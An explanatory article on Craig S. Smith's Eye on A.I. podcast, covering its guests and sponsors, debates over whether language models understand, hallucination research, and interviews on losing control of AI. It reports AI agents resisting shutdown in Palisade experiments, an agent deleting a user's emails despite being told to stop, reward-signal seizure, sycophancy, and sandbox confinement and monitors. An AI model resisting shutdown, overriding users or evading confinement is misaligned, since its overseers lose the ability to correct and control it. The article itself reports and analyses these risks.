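# Craig S. Smith's Eye on A.I. podcast: interviews on AI progress and risk

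## Craig S. Smith and how his podcast works

Eye on A.I. is an interview podcast about artificial intelligence. Its host, Craig S. Smith, is a former New York Times correspondent and executive who also writes about AI for Forbes. Since October 2018 he has interviewed researchers, company founders and government officials about what AI systems can do, how people build them and what could go wrong. His guests have included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, three of the scientists behind modern AI.

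Much of the argument on the show concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Guests disagree about whether these models understand anything, and about how hard it will be to achieve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The guests who worry most are thinking of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. They regard a superintelligence with the wrong aims as an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

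### From the Times to a podcast

Smith spent most of his career abroad, first for The Wall Street Journal and then for the Times. According to *Craig Smith*, a profile by the think tank CogWorld, he rejoined the Times in late 2011 as its managing director for China, and founded and ran the paper's first foreign-language site. In late 2016 he came back to North America to write about Canada. He retired from the Times in 2018 and afterwards worked for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US Congress. His Forbes biography, *Craig S. Smith*, dates his work for the commission from 2021.

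The podcast grew out of the Canadian posting. Smith told Innovating Canada that he was reporting on Toronto's technology industry when he spent an afternoon with Hinton, who introduced him to neural networks. He wrote a profile of Hinton for the Times, then turned to AI full time, taking online courses and going to conferences, where he could interview leading researchers. The Times did not want stories about them, so he started the podcast to do the interviews anyway. "I did not consider an audience at that time, only my own interest," he said. He said the show was well established by the time ChatGPT was released to the public.

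Smith usually interviews one guest, occasionally two. Play Podcasts' *Eye On A.I* (2026) lists a median episode length of 49 minutes, with most episodes between 40 and 56. The early episodes were about half as long, and none of the first ten ran past 34 minutes. Because guests usually appear alone, researchers who disagree generally do so in separate episodes, sometimes years apart, and Smith has to put one side's objections to the other.

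The publisher still calls the show biweekly, but Play Podcasts counts 82 episodes in 2025, about three a fortnight. Pod Engine's *Eye On A.I* (2026) gives the latest total, 428 episodes as of 16 October 2026. Play Podcasts had only 354 on 12 June. Reaching 428 from there would have required about four new episodes a week, roughly twice the pace of the show's own listings for July, so the two directories are probably not counting the same things. Reissues may account for part of the gap. For example, interviews with Steffen Cruz of Macrocosmos and Eamonn Maguire of Proton came out in April 2026 and again under new titles in May. The number of separate conversations is therefore somewhat lower than these totals.

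### The guests, 2018 to 2026

Smith's first guest was Jack Clark, then strategy and communications director at OpenAI. According to the archive on the podcast's site, they discussed the chance that countries could agree on, and keep to, international norms to stop dangerous AI applications from spreading. They also discussed whether the technology was escaping the big companies' laboratories, and a comparison by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, of the arrival of AI to the discovery of fire. A second, "archival" episode with Clark covered using AI to build AI systems faster, and how long it would be before AI did all of that work.

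The podcast covered AI governance from its first half hour, mostly as a problem for governments. In episode 5, Smith and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had moved from Oxford to OpenAI, discussed whether regulation could steer machine learning away from "the nightmare scenarios popularly imagined". Around the same time, Smith was also surveying the field by region, with guests from Yandex in Russia, the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa and the Indian Institute of Science, and with the investor Kai-Fu Lee on China.

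In 2019 scientists became the main guests. Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), appeared in episode 11. Yoshua Bengio came on in episode 12 with his brother Samy, who led a research team at Google, in what the show billed as their first interview together. LeCun followed in episode 17. Yoshua Bengio, LeCun and Hinton had just won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Hinton, whose afternoon with Smith had led to the podcast, did not appear until after episode 39. By the spring of 2020 Smith was also interviewing members of the national security commission.

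The mix of guests in 2026 is very different, though it still includes scientists. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher and the guest in episode 14, came back in April. Terrence Sejnowski, who built an early form of neural network with Hinton, returned in May to discuss whether ChatGPT is conscious. The philosopher Philip Goff discussed a related question in June, and in July the biologist Kate Adamala explained how her laboratory had assembled a cell from purified molecules. A run of April episodes covered India's prospects in AI. Rephonic's *Eye On A.I*, an undated listing probably from late summer or autumn, includes several interviews with Ukrainians who build armed drones.

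Most of the other guests run or represent companies. The last three episodes in Pod Engine's October list are fairly typical: Dan O'Connell of the software company Front talks about why AI is burning out good employees, Sutskever about how AI understands the world, and Iskander Malikov of Trioma about cheap access to AI models. The Sutskever episode, dated 9 October 2026, may well be a reissue, since Smith had interviewed him before.

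### How much of the show concerns risk

The show deals with the dangers of AI less often than its famous interviews suggest. The publisher's directory, Eye on A.I. (2026), has notes for thirty episodes from #283 in September 2025 to #313 in January 2026, with #310 missing. Because the notes are written partly to attract listeners, they are poor evidence of what a guest argued, but they identify the topics well enough for a rough count of episodes by main subject.

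A shorter run of episodes covers the summer of 2026. It combines the notes for 20 June to 29 July in Eye on A.I. (2026) with the 30 July episode from the publisher's Eye on A.I. page. The Adamala interview appears twice in that period but is counted once here.

| Main subject | September 2025 to January 2026 | 20 June to 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company products and business use | 23 | 9 |
| Research ideas | 5 | 2 |
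| AI safety | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 11 |

The single safety episode, #306, is the only one of the thirty that appears to be about losing control of AI. In it, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research discussed experiments where AI agents (models that can use tools to take actions as well as produce text) tried to avoid being shut down. Episode #301 has "AI Safety System" in its title but is about cameras in truck cabs. The "other" episode is an interview with the futurist Jamie Metzl on the governance of gene editing.

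Some of the sorting is arguable. Two of the five research episodes, one with Eiso Kant of Poolside and one on Manifest AI's alternative to the usual design of language models, are about a company's own approach to building AI, so a stricter count would move them to the first row. An interview with BrainChip's marketing chief about brain-inspired chips could move from the first row to research. These changes wouldn't affect the safety row.

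One episode from the summer run is harder to classify. Devvret Rishi of the data-security company Rubrik told Smith about a small-scale loss of control, in which an agent kept deleting a person's emails while that person was asking it to stop. They also discussed agents that give work to other agents without a human watching. The episode is in the first row because the conversation leads to Rubrik's product, which checks each action of an agent against a company's rules, but it could fairly be counted as safety. Danger typically enters the business interviews this way. Oren Michaels, who heads the permissions-software firm Barndoor AI, gave a simple illustration of the alignment problem in his June episode (Eye on A.I., 2026) when he compared agents to enthusiastic interns who will certainly do something when asked, though perhaps not what the person intended.

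A count by main subject also misses passages on risk inside episodes about something else, where sceptics of catastrophe make some of their case. The timed list for Stefano Ermon's interview on a new kind of language model (#311) gives about two and a half minutes to "Model Control and Safety". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, spent nearly six minutes of his February 2026 interview on "The Problem With AGI Fear". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities. The notes to Sejnowski's episode describe ChatGPT as "not a threat to humanity".

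The two runs of episodes, one of about four months and the other of about six weeks, also can't represent all eight years of the show. Neither includes the interviews in which Bengio and Connor Leahy, the head of an AI safety company, talked about losing control of AI, and the share of safety episodes may have been higher when those appeared. The Ukrainian drone interviews are outside both runs too, though they concern a different danger, weapons that work as their makers intend. The proportion is clear enough for the recent show, where one episode in 41 was about safety, or two if Rishi's counts.

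### Sponsors and the choice of guests

Many of the show's guests come from companies, so it matters who sponsors it. The show has had two kinds of sponsorship. The first to be labeled was a set of interviews in which the guest's company was the sponsor. Episode 23, with two founders of Determined AI, which made tools for machine-learning teams, began what Smith called "a periodic series of sponsored episodes". Episode 26, with the founders of Labelbox, was the second. Smith told listeners about the sponsorship both times, and no other episode among the first 39 has the label.

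The other kind is ordinary advertising, where a company pays for a message in an episode about something else. My Podcast Data's *Eye On A.I* (2025) reproduces notes from the summer of 2024 that include messages for the online therapy service BetterHelp, Shopify, the compliance firm Vanta, and Oracle and its subsidiary NetSuite. At least seventeen of the thirty episodes from #283 to #313 have an advertiser. Thirteen of those carry a message for AGNTCY, which promotes an open network for AI agents, and four carry one for Oracle's cloud service. The brokerage tastytrade began advertising early in 2026.

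Some companies have both supplied a guest and sponsored an episode. Avi Kedmi, the chief executive of SysAid, which sells software for IT departments, was the guest in #196 on 5 July 2024. The notes to that interview include a discount link for SysAid's product, and SysAid sponsored #197 eight days later. Modulate, a voice-AI company, supplied the guest for #320 in February 2026 and bought advertising in #327 in March.

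These overlaps show that some guests' companies had a commercial relationship with the podcast within weeks of the interview, but not that anyone paid to be interviewed. In both cases the interview came first, so the company may have decided to advertise because it was pleased with its episode, though the parties could also have made their agreement before the interview was published. None of the 23 business interviews in the 2025–26 run has the label that Smith used for Determined AI and Labelbox. Perhaps no guest paid, or perhaps the labelling lapsed, and we can't tell which from the notes alone.

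The guest list may also reflect Smith's interests, as it did at the start. He told Innovating Canada that a conversation with Ece Kamar of Microsoft had made the idea of a "society" of agents a focus for him, and that he expected networks of agents to do much of the economy's routine work within ten years. With that view, he would want to talk to people selling agents whether or not they bought advertising. Eleven of the thirty titles from #283 to #313 contain the word "agent" or "agentic". Still, Smith started the podcast with himself as the intended listener, and the notes to many of these episodes are written for someone else. The notes for #288, with the head of the software company Dataiku, recommend the conversation to business leaders and technology chiefs as "your playbook for the future of enterprise AI".

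There is even less evidence of commercial influence on the interviews about risk. AGNTCY, whose business is getting more agents into use, sponsored #306, the episode about agents that resist being shut down.

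## The interviews on what language models understand

Between January and March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Smith put out interviews with Hinton, LeCun and Sutskever. The Sutskever interview deals most directly with whether a language model understands anything, and it is the best documented of the three because Smith published an edited transcript.

### Sutskever on prediction and understanding

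Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was then its chief scientist. He had begun working with Hinton at 17. He and Smith talked shortly before the release of GPT-4. Eye on A.I. (2023) released the interview on 15 March, and the transcript appeared on HackerNoon below a short essay in which Smith asks whether AI is moving too fast. The transcript omits some of the conversation, including remarks on climate change and poverty that the show notes mention.

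Smith objected that a language model gets its knowledge from language, while most human knowledge is not linguistic. He also argued that because the model's objective is to continue a prompt in a statistically consistent way, it has no grasp of the reality behind the words. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it correctly identified him as a journalist and named the newspapers he had worked for, but "it went on and on about awards that I've never won". Researchers call such fluent falsehoods hallucinations.

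Sutskever said he was not confident these limits would still be there in two years. In response to the second part of the objection, he said that learning statistical regularities "is a far bigger deal than meets the eye", because a model can predict text well only if it captures the process that produced the text. To predict the next line of a commentary on a chess game, for example, it helps to know where the pieces are. For text from the internet, the process includes people's thoughts, feelings, circumstances and dealings with one another. Sutskever thought that a model learns a compressed representation of all this, which becomes more accurate as the model's predictions improve.

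His own example was a chatbot that turned combative when a user told it that Google was a better search engine than Bing. He accepted that one could describe this as predicting what people would do, but suggested that psychological language was beginning to fit such systems. The example is weak evidence of understanding, since Smith could agree that the model had picked up how people behave in arguments and still deny that it understood the argument. The chess case is stronger evidence because the model needs information about something other than the wording.

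Sutskever answered the first part of the objection with the example of colour. A neural network represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. He said that a model that had seen only text had embeddings that placed purple closer to blue than to red, and red closer to orange than to purple. A sighted person notices such differences at once, while a text-only model learns them later and more slowly. Sutskever concluded that images are useful to a language model but not necessary.

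The model here has learned how colours relate to one another. That may be enough to answer questions about mixing paint, but it would not let the model pick out the purple object in a photograph. Smith was worried partly about this link between words and things, and the colour example does not resolve that part of his worry.

Finally, Sutskever addressed the invented awards. He said a language model is better at learning about the world than at producing good outputs, so OpenAI adds a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the training rewards good ones. Smith thought using large numbers of human trainers sounded like an inefficient way to teach a model about reality. Sutskever disagreed, saying that the model already knew what it needed to know about reality and that the trainers, whose AI tools did most of the work, were teaching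 it how to behave. He saw "quite a high chance" that this approach would "address hallucinations completely", but said it remained to be seen whether the model would really learn.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had appeared on the show a month earlier. According to the notes published on 16 February (Eye on A.I., 2023), he discussed the limits of language models and his own design, the joint embedding predictive architecture. The notes wrongly describe it as a way of modelling language that embeds text and images together. The architecture learns abstract representations instead of generating predictions pixel by pixel, as French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* explains, and it typically embeds two parts of the same input.

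Suppose the input is a video clip with one part hidden. One network turns the visible part into an embedding, and another does the same for the hidden part. A third network predicts the second embedding from the first, and training reduces the difference between the predicted embedding and the actual one. The system never has to fill in the missing pixels. If a car is driving past a row of trees, the embeddings can keep the position of the car, which is predictable, and drop the movement of each leaf, which isn't. The designers do have to prevent the networks from giving every clip the same embedding, because the predictions would then always be correct and the system would learn nothing.

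LeCun wants this kind of learning because he thinks an intelligent system needs a world model. In an April 2026 talk reported by Brown University (2026), he defined a world model as a system that predicts what state would follow from the current state of the world and an imagined action. A machine with such a model can plan by trying out actions in it before acting. In another talk, covered in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, LeCun said that many animals can plan down to the most basic levels and language models cannot.

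He has also acknowledged that language models did better than he expected. For years he had argued for self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data without human labels. But he wrote in a publication of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that he had not expected it to succeed mainly in language.

Smith put LeCun's view to Sutskever, who had read LeCun's written proposal and thought its differences from current methods were "not very significant". Sutskever disputed the claim that current methods struggle to predict things that are both uncertain and high-dimensional, meaning they take a great many numbers to describe. A model can give a probability to every word that might come next because the number of words is limited, but nobody can list every picture that might come next in a video.

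Sutskever's answer was that transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, already deal with this problem. There are countless ways to write the next page of a book, and they handle it "just fine". OpenAI had also trained a transformer on pixels, with good results. The method is to break one impossible prediction into many manageable ones. For a page of n words,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

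where each factor is the probability of one word given the words before it. At each step the model only has to choose from a fixed vocabulary. An image works in the same way once someone has written it out as a string of pixels.

Sutskever was right about this, and the image generators he cited already existed. But LeCun could accept the point and keep most of his argument, because a system that can predict every pixel may still devote most of its effort to details such as leaves. Predicting the next page of a book also doesn't involve choosing an action and foreseeing its result.

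LeCun's architecture has since produced working systems. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the abstract of the paper on V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and a small amount of data from robots. The model scored 77.3% on a test of recognising motions and set a record for predicting what people would do next. Its developers also joined it to a language model, so the two approaches can work together.

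### Hinton's forward-forward algorithm

Hinton's interview, released on 19 January (Eye on A.I., 2023), was mainly about brains. He discussed a learning method that he considered a more plausible account of how the cerebral cortex learns. In an earlier conversation with Smith (Synced, 2021), Hinton said that his main goal in life had been to understand how the brain works and described AI technology as "useful spinoff".

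Engineers normally train neural networks by backpropagation. They run data forward through the network's layers, measure the error in the output, and work backward through them to calculate how each connection should change. It is hard to see how a brain could do this. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm has no backward pass. According to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), he chose the name because the network makes two forward passes, one with good data and one with bad. The bad data might be a picture of a handwritten 7 with the label "3".

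Each layer has its own goal. It computes a number called goodness, usually the sum of the squares of its units' activities, and training pushes the goodness up for real data and down for false data. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives the rule by which a layer judges whether its input is real:

p(real) = σ(Σⱼ yⱼ² − θ).

Here yⱼ is the activity of unit j, θ is a threshold, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a layer has three units with activities 1, 2 and 1. Its goodness is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. With a threshold of 4, the probability that the data is real is σ(6 − 4) = σ(2), or about 0.88. If the data is real, this is nearly right and the layer needs only a small change, but if the data is false, it is badly wrong and training pushes the activities down strongly.

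Before passing its activities on, the layer scales them to a standard overall size, so that only their pattern reaches the next layer. In the example, it divides them by √6 to get about 0.41, 0.82 and 0.41. Without this scaling, the next layer could determine the verdict from the size of the numbers and would have nothing to learn.

The Forward-Forward algorithm had little theory behind it at first. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) notes that the choice of the sum of squares had no derivation, and looks for the best number for a layer to compute when it has to tell real data from false. When Radical Ventures, in which Hinton is an investor, asked him if the algorithm brought him closer to understanding the brain, he said, "That's the hope. Although I may be the only person that thinks that."

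The algorithm is only indirectly relevant to the argument about language models. Sutskever told Smith that he first believed in large neural networks because the brain is "just a neural network with slow neurons", so an artificial network should be able to do what the brain does. If Hinton is right about the cortex, brains and language models learn in different ways. They might still acquire similar knowledge, but Sutskever's comparison would then give less reason to expect it.

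### Consciousness and what models still lack

Hinton has moved toward seeing machines as minds. In June 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, that he believed current models were "already conscious". Smith had released his interview with Sejnowski, Hinton's old collaborator, a week earlier, and the notes to Eye on A.I.'s *Is ChatGPT Conscious?* (2026) suggest a very different view. They describe ChatGPT as an "alien intelligence" that has absorbed more knowledge than any brain could but is empty when nobody is talking to it. According to the notes, the things it lacks include goals and the constant flow of self-generated thought that defines consciousness. They also report that leading cognitive scientists can't agree on whether ChatGPT understands, because the word "understanding" is so ambiguous.

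Sejnowski points out that a fly with 100,000 neurons can fly, find food and reproduce, while a supercomputer costing $100 million can't. He used the same example in the 1980s to silence a room of AI researchers at MIT. It illustrates a point similar to LeCun's, that skill with language is only part of intelligence, but it doesn't show whether a system without a body could understand what it reads.

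The interview's recording date is unclear. Another episode that Eye on A.I. released the same week refers to a "mid-2025" target as still in the future, so at least some of that month's releases may have been old recordings. If this interview was one of them, Sejnowski was talking about an earlier version of ChatGPT.

Two guests in November 2025 discussed related gaps, according to the notes in Eye on A.I. Fei-Fei Li talked about world models that build consistent three-dimensional spaces, and about the search for a training objective that would do for them what predicting the next word does for language models. The neuroscientist Karl Friston discussed systems that explicitly measure their own uncertainty, which he hopes will reduce hallucinations.

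### Did human feedback end hallucinations?

Hallucination was still a problem in September 2025, when researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech published *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which explains why it had lasted. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

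Their explanation fits Smith's awards well. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays and a particular journalist's prizes don't. Kalai and colleagues proved that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right, which the usual training tends to ensure. So a model could learn a great deal about journalists and their careers, as Sutskever argued, and still make up the awards.

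Kalai and colleagues cite research in which human feedback reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But they argue that the field's tests work against it, because developers want high scores and most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave none and the tenth gave only some. On such a test, a model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 points for guessing and none for abstaining, so it should always guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human judges often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their feedback may also reward sounding sure.

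Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for mistakes accordingly. For a required confidence of t, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, or 9 points when t is 0.9. A guess from the model that is 60% sure would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average, so it would do better to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tried a similar idea in training, with rewards for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. These rewards came from automatic checks of the answers, not from human judges, but Sutskever had told Smith that "some other variant" of the human teaching loop might be what worked.

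Models have improved considerably since then. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above zero on a test of difficult factual questions that deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining, which means they were right barely more often than wrong. The top score on the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 54 out of 100, even though that version dropped questions that had become too easy. The test's hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong, which is a hallucination rate of roughly two-thirds.

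In November 2026, Губайловский reported in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* on a Stanford study that tested twenty language models from 2024 to 2026 for 50 widely cited quirks. Nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished. Invented references to research papers, once a notorious fault, had almost disappeared from the newest models. Three quirks had grown worse, including the tendency to flatter the user, which human feedback can cause directly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o praise users' ideas indiscriminately, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' momentary likes and dislikes.

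Sutskever was therefore right that further training could greatly reduce hallucinations, but too optimistic that human feedback had a high chance of ending them completely. Sejnowski, by contrast, thinks hallucinations come with creativity and are not a flaw to engineer away. That also seems too strong. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. It would also be useless for anything new, which is perhaps what Sejnowski had in mind.

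### Text and vision in 2026

Sutskever's claim that text is enough is hard to test because the leading models now also learn from images, but we can compare how well they handle text and images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are simple for people, in groups of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. Several models fail it, though any of them could presumably explain that purple is closer to blue than to red.

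The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to get all four variants right four times each, the average for those five fell to 86%. On this stricter measure, the top nine models did worse with images, scoring 83% to 97% on groups of text questions and 64% to 89% on groups with images. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, most often because a model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects.

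Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A model can work through a sum in words, but further reasoning helps little if it has misread the picture. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical ones.

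These results support Smith's suspicion that a model's command of language can be much better than its grasp of what the language refers to. They are weaker evidence that models lack some basic concept. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail, so the test was bound to find weaknesses. Individual people got about 91% of the original questions right, less than the best models did on a single try. When one of the top twelve models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right every time, which looks more like unreliability than a missing concept.

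*HumanVQA* (2026) found that models' failures were similarly scattered. Of 518 questions about images that at least 85% of people answered correctly, all eleven strong models solved 261, and nine or more models failed on only two. If language models shared one large blind spot, we would expect them to fail on the same questions more often. Neither test measures whether a model can predict the result of an action, so testing LeCun's claim about world models requires a different kind of evidence.

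The weakness in vision is also shrinking quickly. On the strict measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the vision tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2%, slightly above its score for reasoning and language.

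## The interviews on whether AI could escape human control

Miles Brundage, the guest in episode 5, was one of the first researchers to talk to Smith about how AI might go badly wrong. Eye on A.I. lists the episode's subject as "the policy side of AI security", and Brundage's work at the time was mostly about misuse. Earlier in 2018 he was the lead author of a report on how criminals, governments and propagandists might use AI. In 2023 Smith released five interviews on a different danger, that AI systems might act against their builders' wishes. Two were with Yoshua Bengio, two with Connor Leahy and one with Yann LeCun. The episode notes mostly list subjects, but all three guests made their arguments at length elsewhere.

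### Bengio and the pause letter

Bengio signed the pause letter on 29 March 2023 and appeared on the show two weeks later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had organised the letter. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, reported in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that the letter asked laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It described the laboratories as caught in an "out-of-control race".

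Bengio signed the letter mainly because AI was advancing so quickly. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he said that "an unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion and that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. Slower progress might have given ordinary regulation time to catch up, which helps to explain why he supported a delay.

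Bengio returned on 6 July, in episode 128, to discuss extinction scenarios, agency in AI systems and regulation. By then he had published two essays on these subjects. *How Rogue AIs may Arise* is about systems that can act in the world without a person checking their actions and could do catastrophic harm.

Because the brain is a biological machine, he sees no reason in principle why an artificial one couldn't learn equally well. A computer that did so would have further advantages. For example, copies of a neural network can each study different material and then pool what they learn by exchanging numbers, while people have to explain things in words. A machine with a human ability to learn would therefore probably overtake people. Bengio (2023) says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that many experts thought superhuman abilities could be only a few years away, though they could also take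 decades.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* contrasts a toaster, a tool that people use for their own ends, with an AI agent, which receives a goal and works out for itself how to reach it. People rarely specify everything they care about, so the agent may reach the goal in a harmful way. It may also adopt intermediate goals that help with almost any task, such as staying in operation. Bengio was particularly worried about systems that learn from rewards. For such a system, taking control of the reward signal might be easier than doing its work, and it would then have a reason to stop people from taking the signal back.

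The catastrophic scenarios in Bengio (2023) range from people who want to commit genocide to unintended misalignment. Someone who wanted to kill a great many people could give that goal to a capable agent, which wouldn't need a body because it could pay or manipulate people to act for it. Bengio therefore did not think solving alignment would be enough. "Even if we knew how to build safe superintelligent AIs", he wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, it would not be clear how to prevent others from building dangerous ones.

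The argument does more to show that a rogue AI is possible than that it would succeed. People could use their own AI systems for defence. Bengio has answered elsewhere that attack is sometimes easier than defence. A new disease, for example, can spread while researchers are still looking for a treatment. He also thinks that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves a serious response, so his case doesn't depend on catastrophe being likely. He wrote the FAQ partly to test his own reasoning, and admitted in it, "I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

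In his April interview, he and Smith also discussed a possible technical answer, his research on world models and "inference machines" (Eye on A.I., 2023). These became the two parts of a design he now calls Scientist AI. The world model generates explanations of the data, and the inference machine calculates how probable an answer is under those explanations. The system would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Developers could also use it to check an agent by asking how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

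Bengio was still defending this proposal in April 2026, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He called it absurd for companies to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors. His critics doubt that the method would be as sound in practice as in theory, and think it may come too late to matter. Even if it works, it addresses only part of his argument, because a system without goals can't pursue the wrong ones but wouldn't stop somebody else from building an agent.

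### Leahy on confinement and CoEm

Leahy's first interview came out on 10 May 2023. He had co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open versions of large language models, and then Conjecture, an alignment company. According to the timestamps in Eye on A.I. (2023), Smith and Leahy spent nearly four minutes on the difficulty of keeping a superintelligence in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to prevent a system from affecting anything outside it. They then discussed AutoGPT, a program that uses ChatGPT to set and carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. A sandbox protects nobody if people connect the system to the internet to make it more useful, as AutoGPT users were doing within weeks of GPT-4's release.

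In Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, Leahy gave a simple account of why an AI system might resist correction. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If its owner tries to switch it off, the robot will resist, "not because it's conscious or it has a will to live", but because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. This is Bengio's point about intermediate goals. The example assumes the robot has no other goal. Its designers could add a goal of obeying the off switch, but they would have to make sure that obedience always took priority, even in situations they hadn't foreseen.

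Leahy and Smith spent about nine minutes on Conjecture's proposed solution, cognitive emulation (CoEm). It aimed to imitate how people reason, not how their neurons work. Developers usually train one very large network and find out afterwards what it can do. Conjecture instead wanted to build systems from smaller parts that reason in steps a person can follow, with limits developers can state in advance.

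If an engineer asks such a system to design a pump, it should produce the calculations and choices a human engineer would make, in a form another engineer can check. If it reaches a good design in a way nobody can follow, the developers should treat that as a fault, because they can't predict what the same hidden ability will do elsewhere. An ordinary language model might still do some of the work, but only in small pieces.

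In June, Spencer Greenberg asked Leahy how feasible it was to build an AI exactly as intelligent as a human, a question listed in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). The question is hard for CoEm because a system that reasons like one engineer but runs a thousand times faster is already superhuman in an important way. The steps the system shows must also be the real causes of its decisions, not a plausible story added afterwards. A company that accepted these limits might lose customers to one that didn't, so CoEm would probably have needed the government intervention that Leahy and Smith also discussed.

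### The Mayak parallel

Leahy's second interview, episode 158, came out on 29 November 2023. Earlier that month, OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Eye on A.I., the conversation began with the dangers of centralised power over AI. About seven minutes covered Mayak, a nuclear site in the Urals that the Soviet Union built in a hurry after the Second World War to make plutonium for its first atomic bomb. Workers released radioactive waste into a nearby river, and in 1957 a waste tank exploded and contaminated a large area. The authorities kept the accident secret for decades.

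The notes record only that Leahy used historical examples to argue for wider governance and responsible development. The comparison is probably with an organisation that is racing a rival and is the only judge of its own safety. This fits later subjects in the interview, including the flaws of self-regulation and a "kill switch" for AI systems. The parallel is weaker as an argument about who should have the technology, because Mayak was a closed, secret site controlled by a few people, so someone who favours open AI models could also use it.

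Open models were a delicate subject for Leahy because he had helped release some himself. He led Conjecture until 2026, and according to the Modern CTO Podcast he has since argued that the safest course may be to ban superintelligence outright, a stronger position than he took in either interview with Smith.

### LeCun's objections

LeCun's interview on AI threats and open source, episode 150, came out between Leahy's two interviews. He set out the same position at greater length in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He thinks people wrongly assume that an intelligent system will want to take control. In his view, the desire to dominate evolved in social species, whose members compete for rank. He says that orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, lack this desire, and that an AI system would have it only if somebody built it in.

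He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with engineers improving the systems and adding guardrails as they go, as they did with jet engines, which took decades to become reliable. If someone did build a dangerous system, in his view, other people's AI systems would be available to stop it.

Leahy's coffee robot is a good reply to the point about domination, because the robot has no desire for rank and still resists its owner. LeCun can answer that engineers would never build a robot with only one goal. So the disagreement is about whether engineers can specify goals and guardrails well enough, and whether they'll have time to correct their mistakes. Jet engines are an encouraging example partly because a faulty engine doesn't try to stop mechanics from repairing it. Bengio's worry about other builders also remains, since a guardrail works only in the systems that have it.

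LeCun told Fridman that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else". He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. If a few companies own all the assistants, they will have great influence over what everyone reads and believes. He wants open models for much the same reason that people want a free press. He thinks keeping AI closed for security reasons would lead to that concentration of power.

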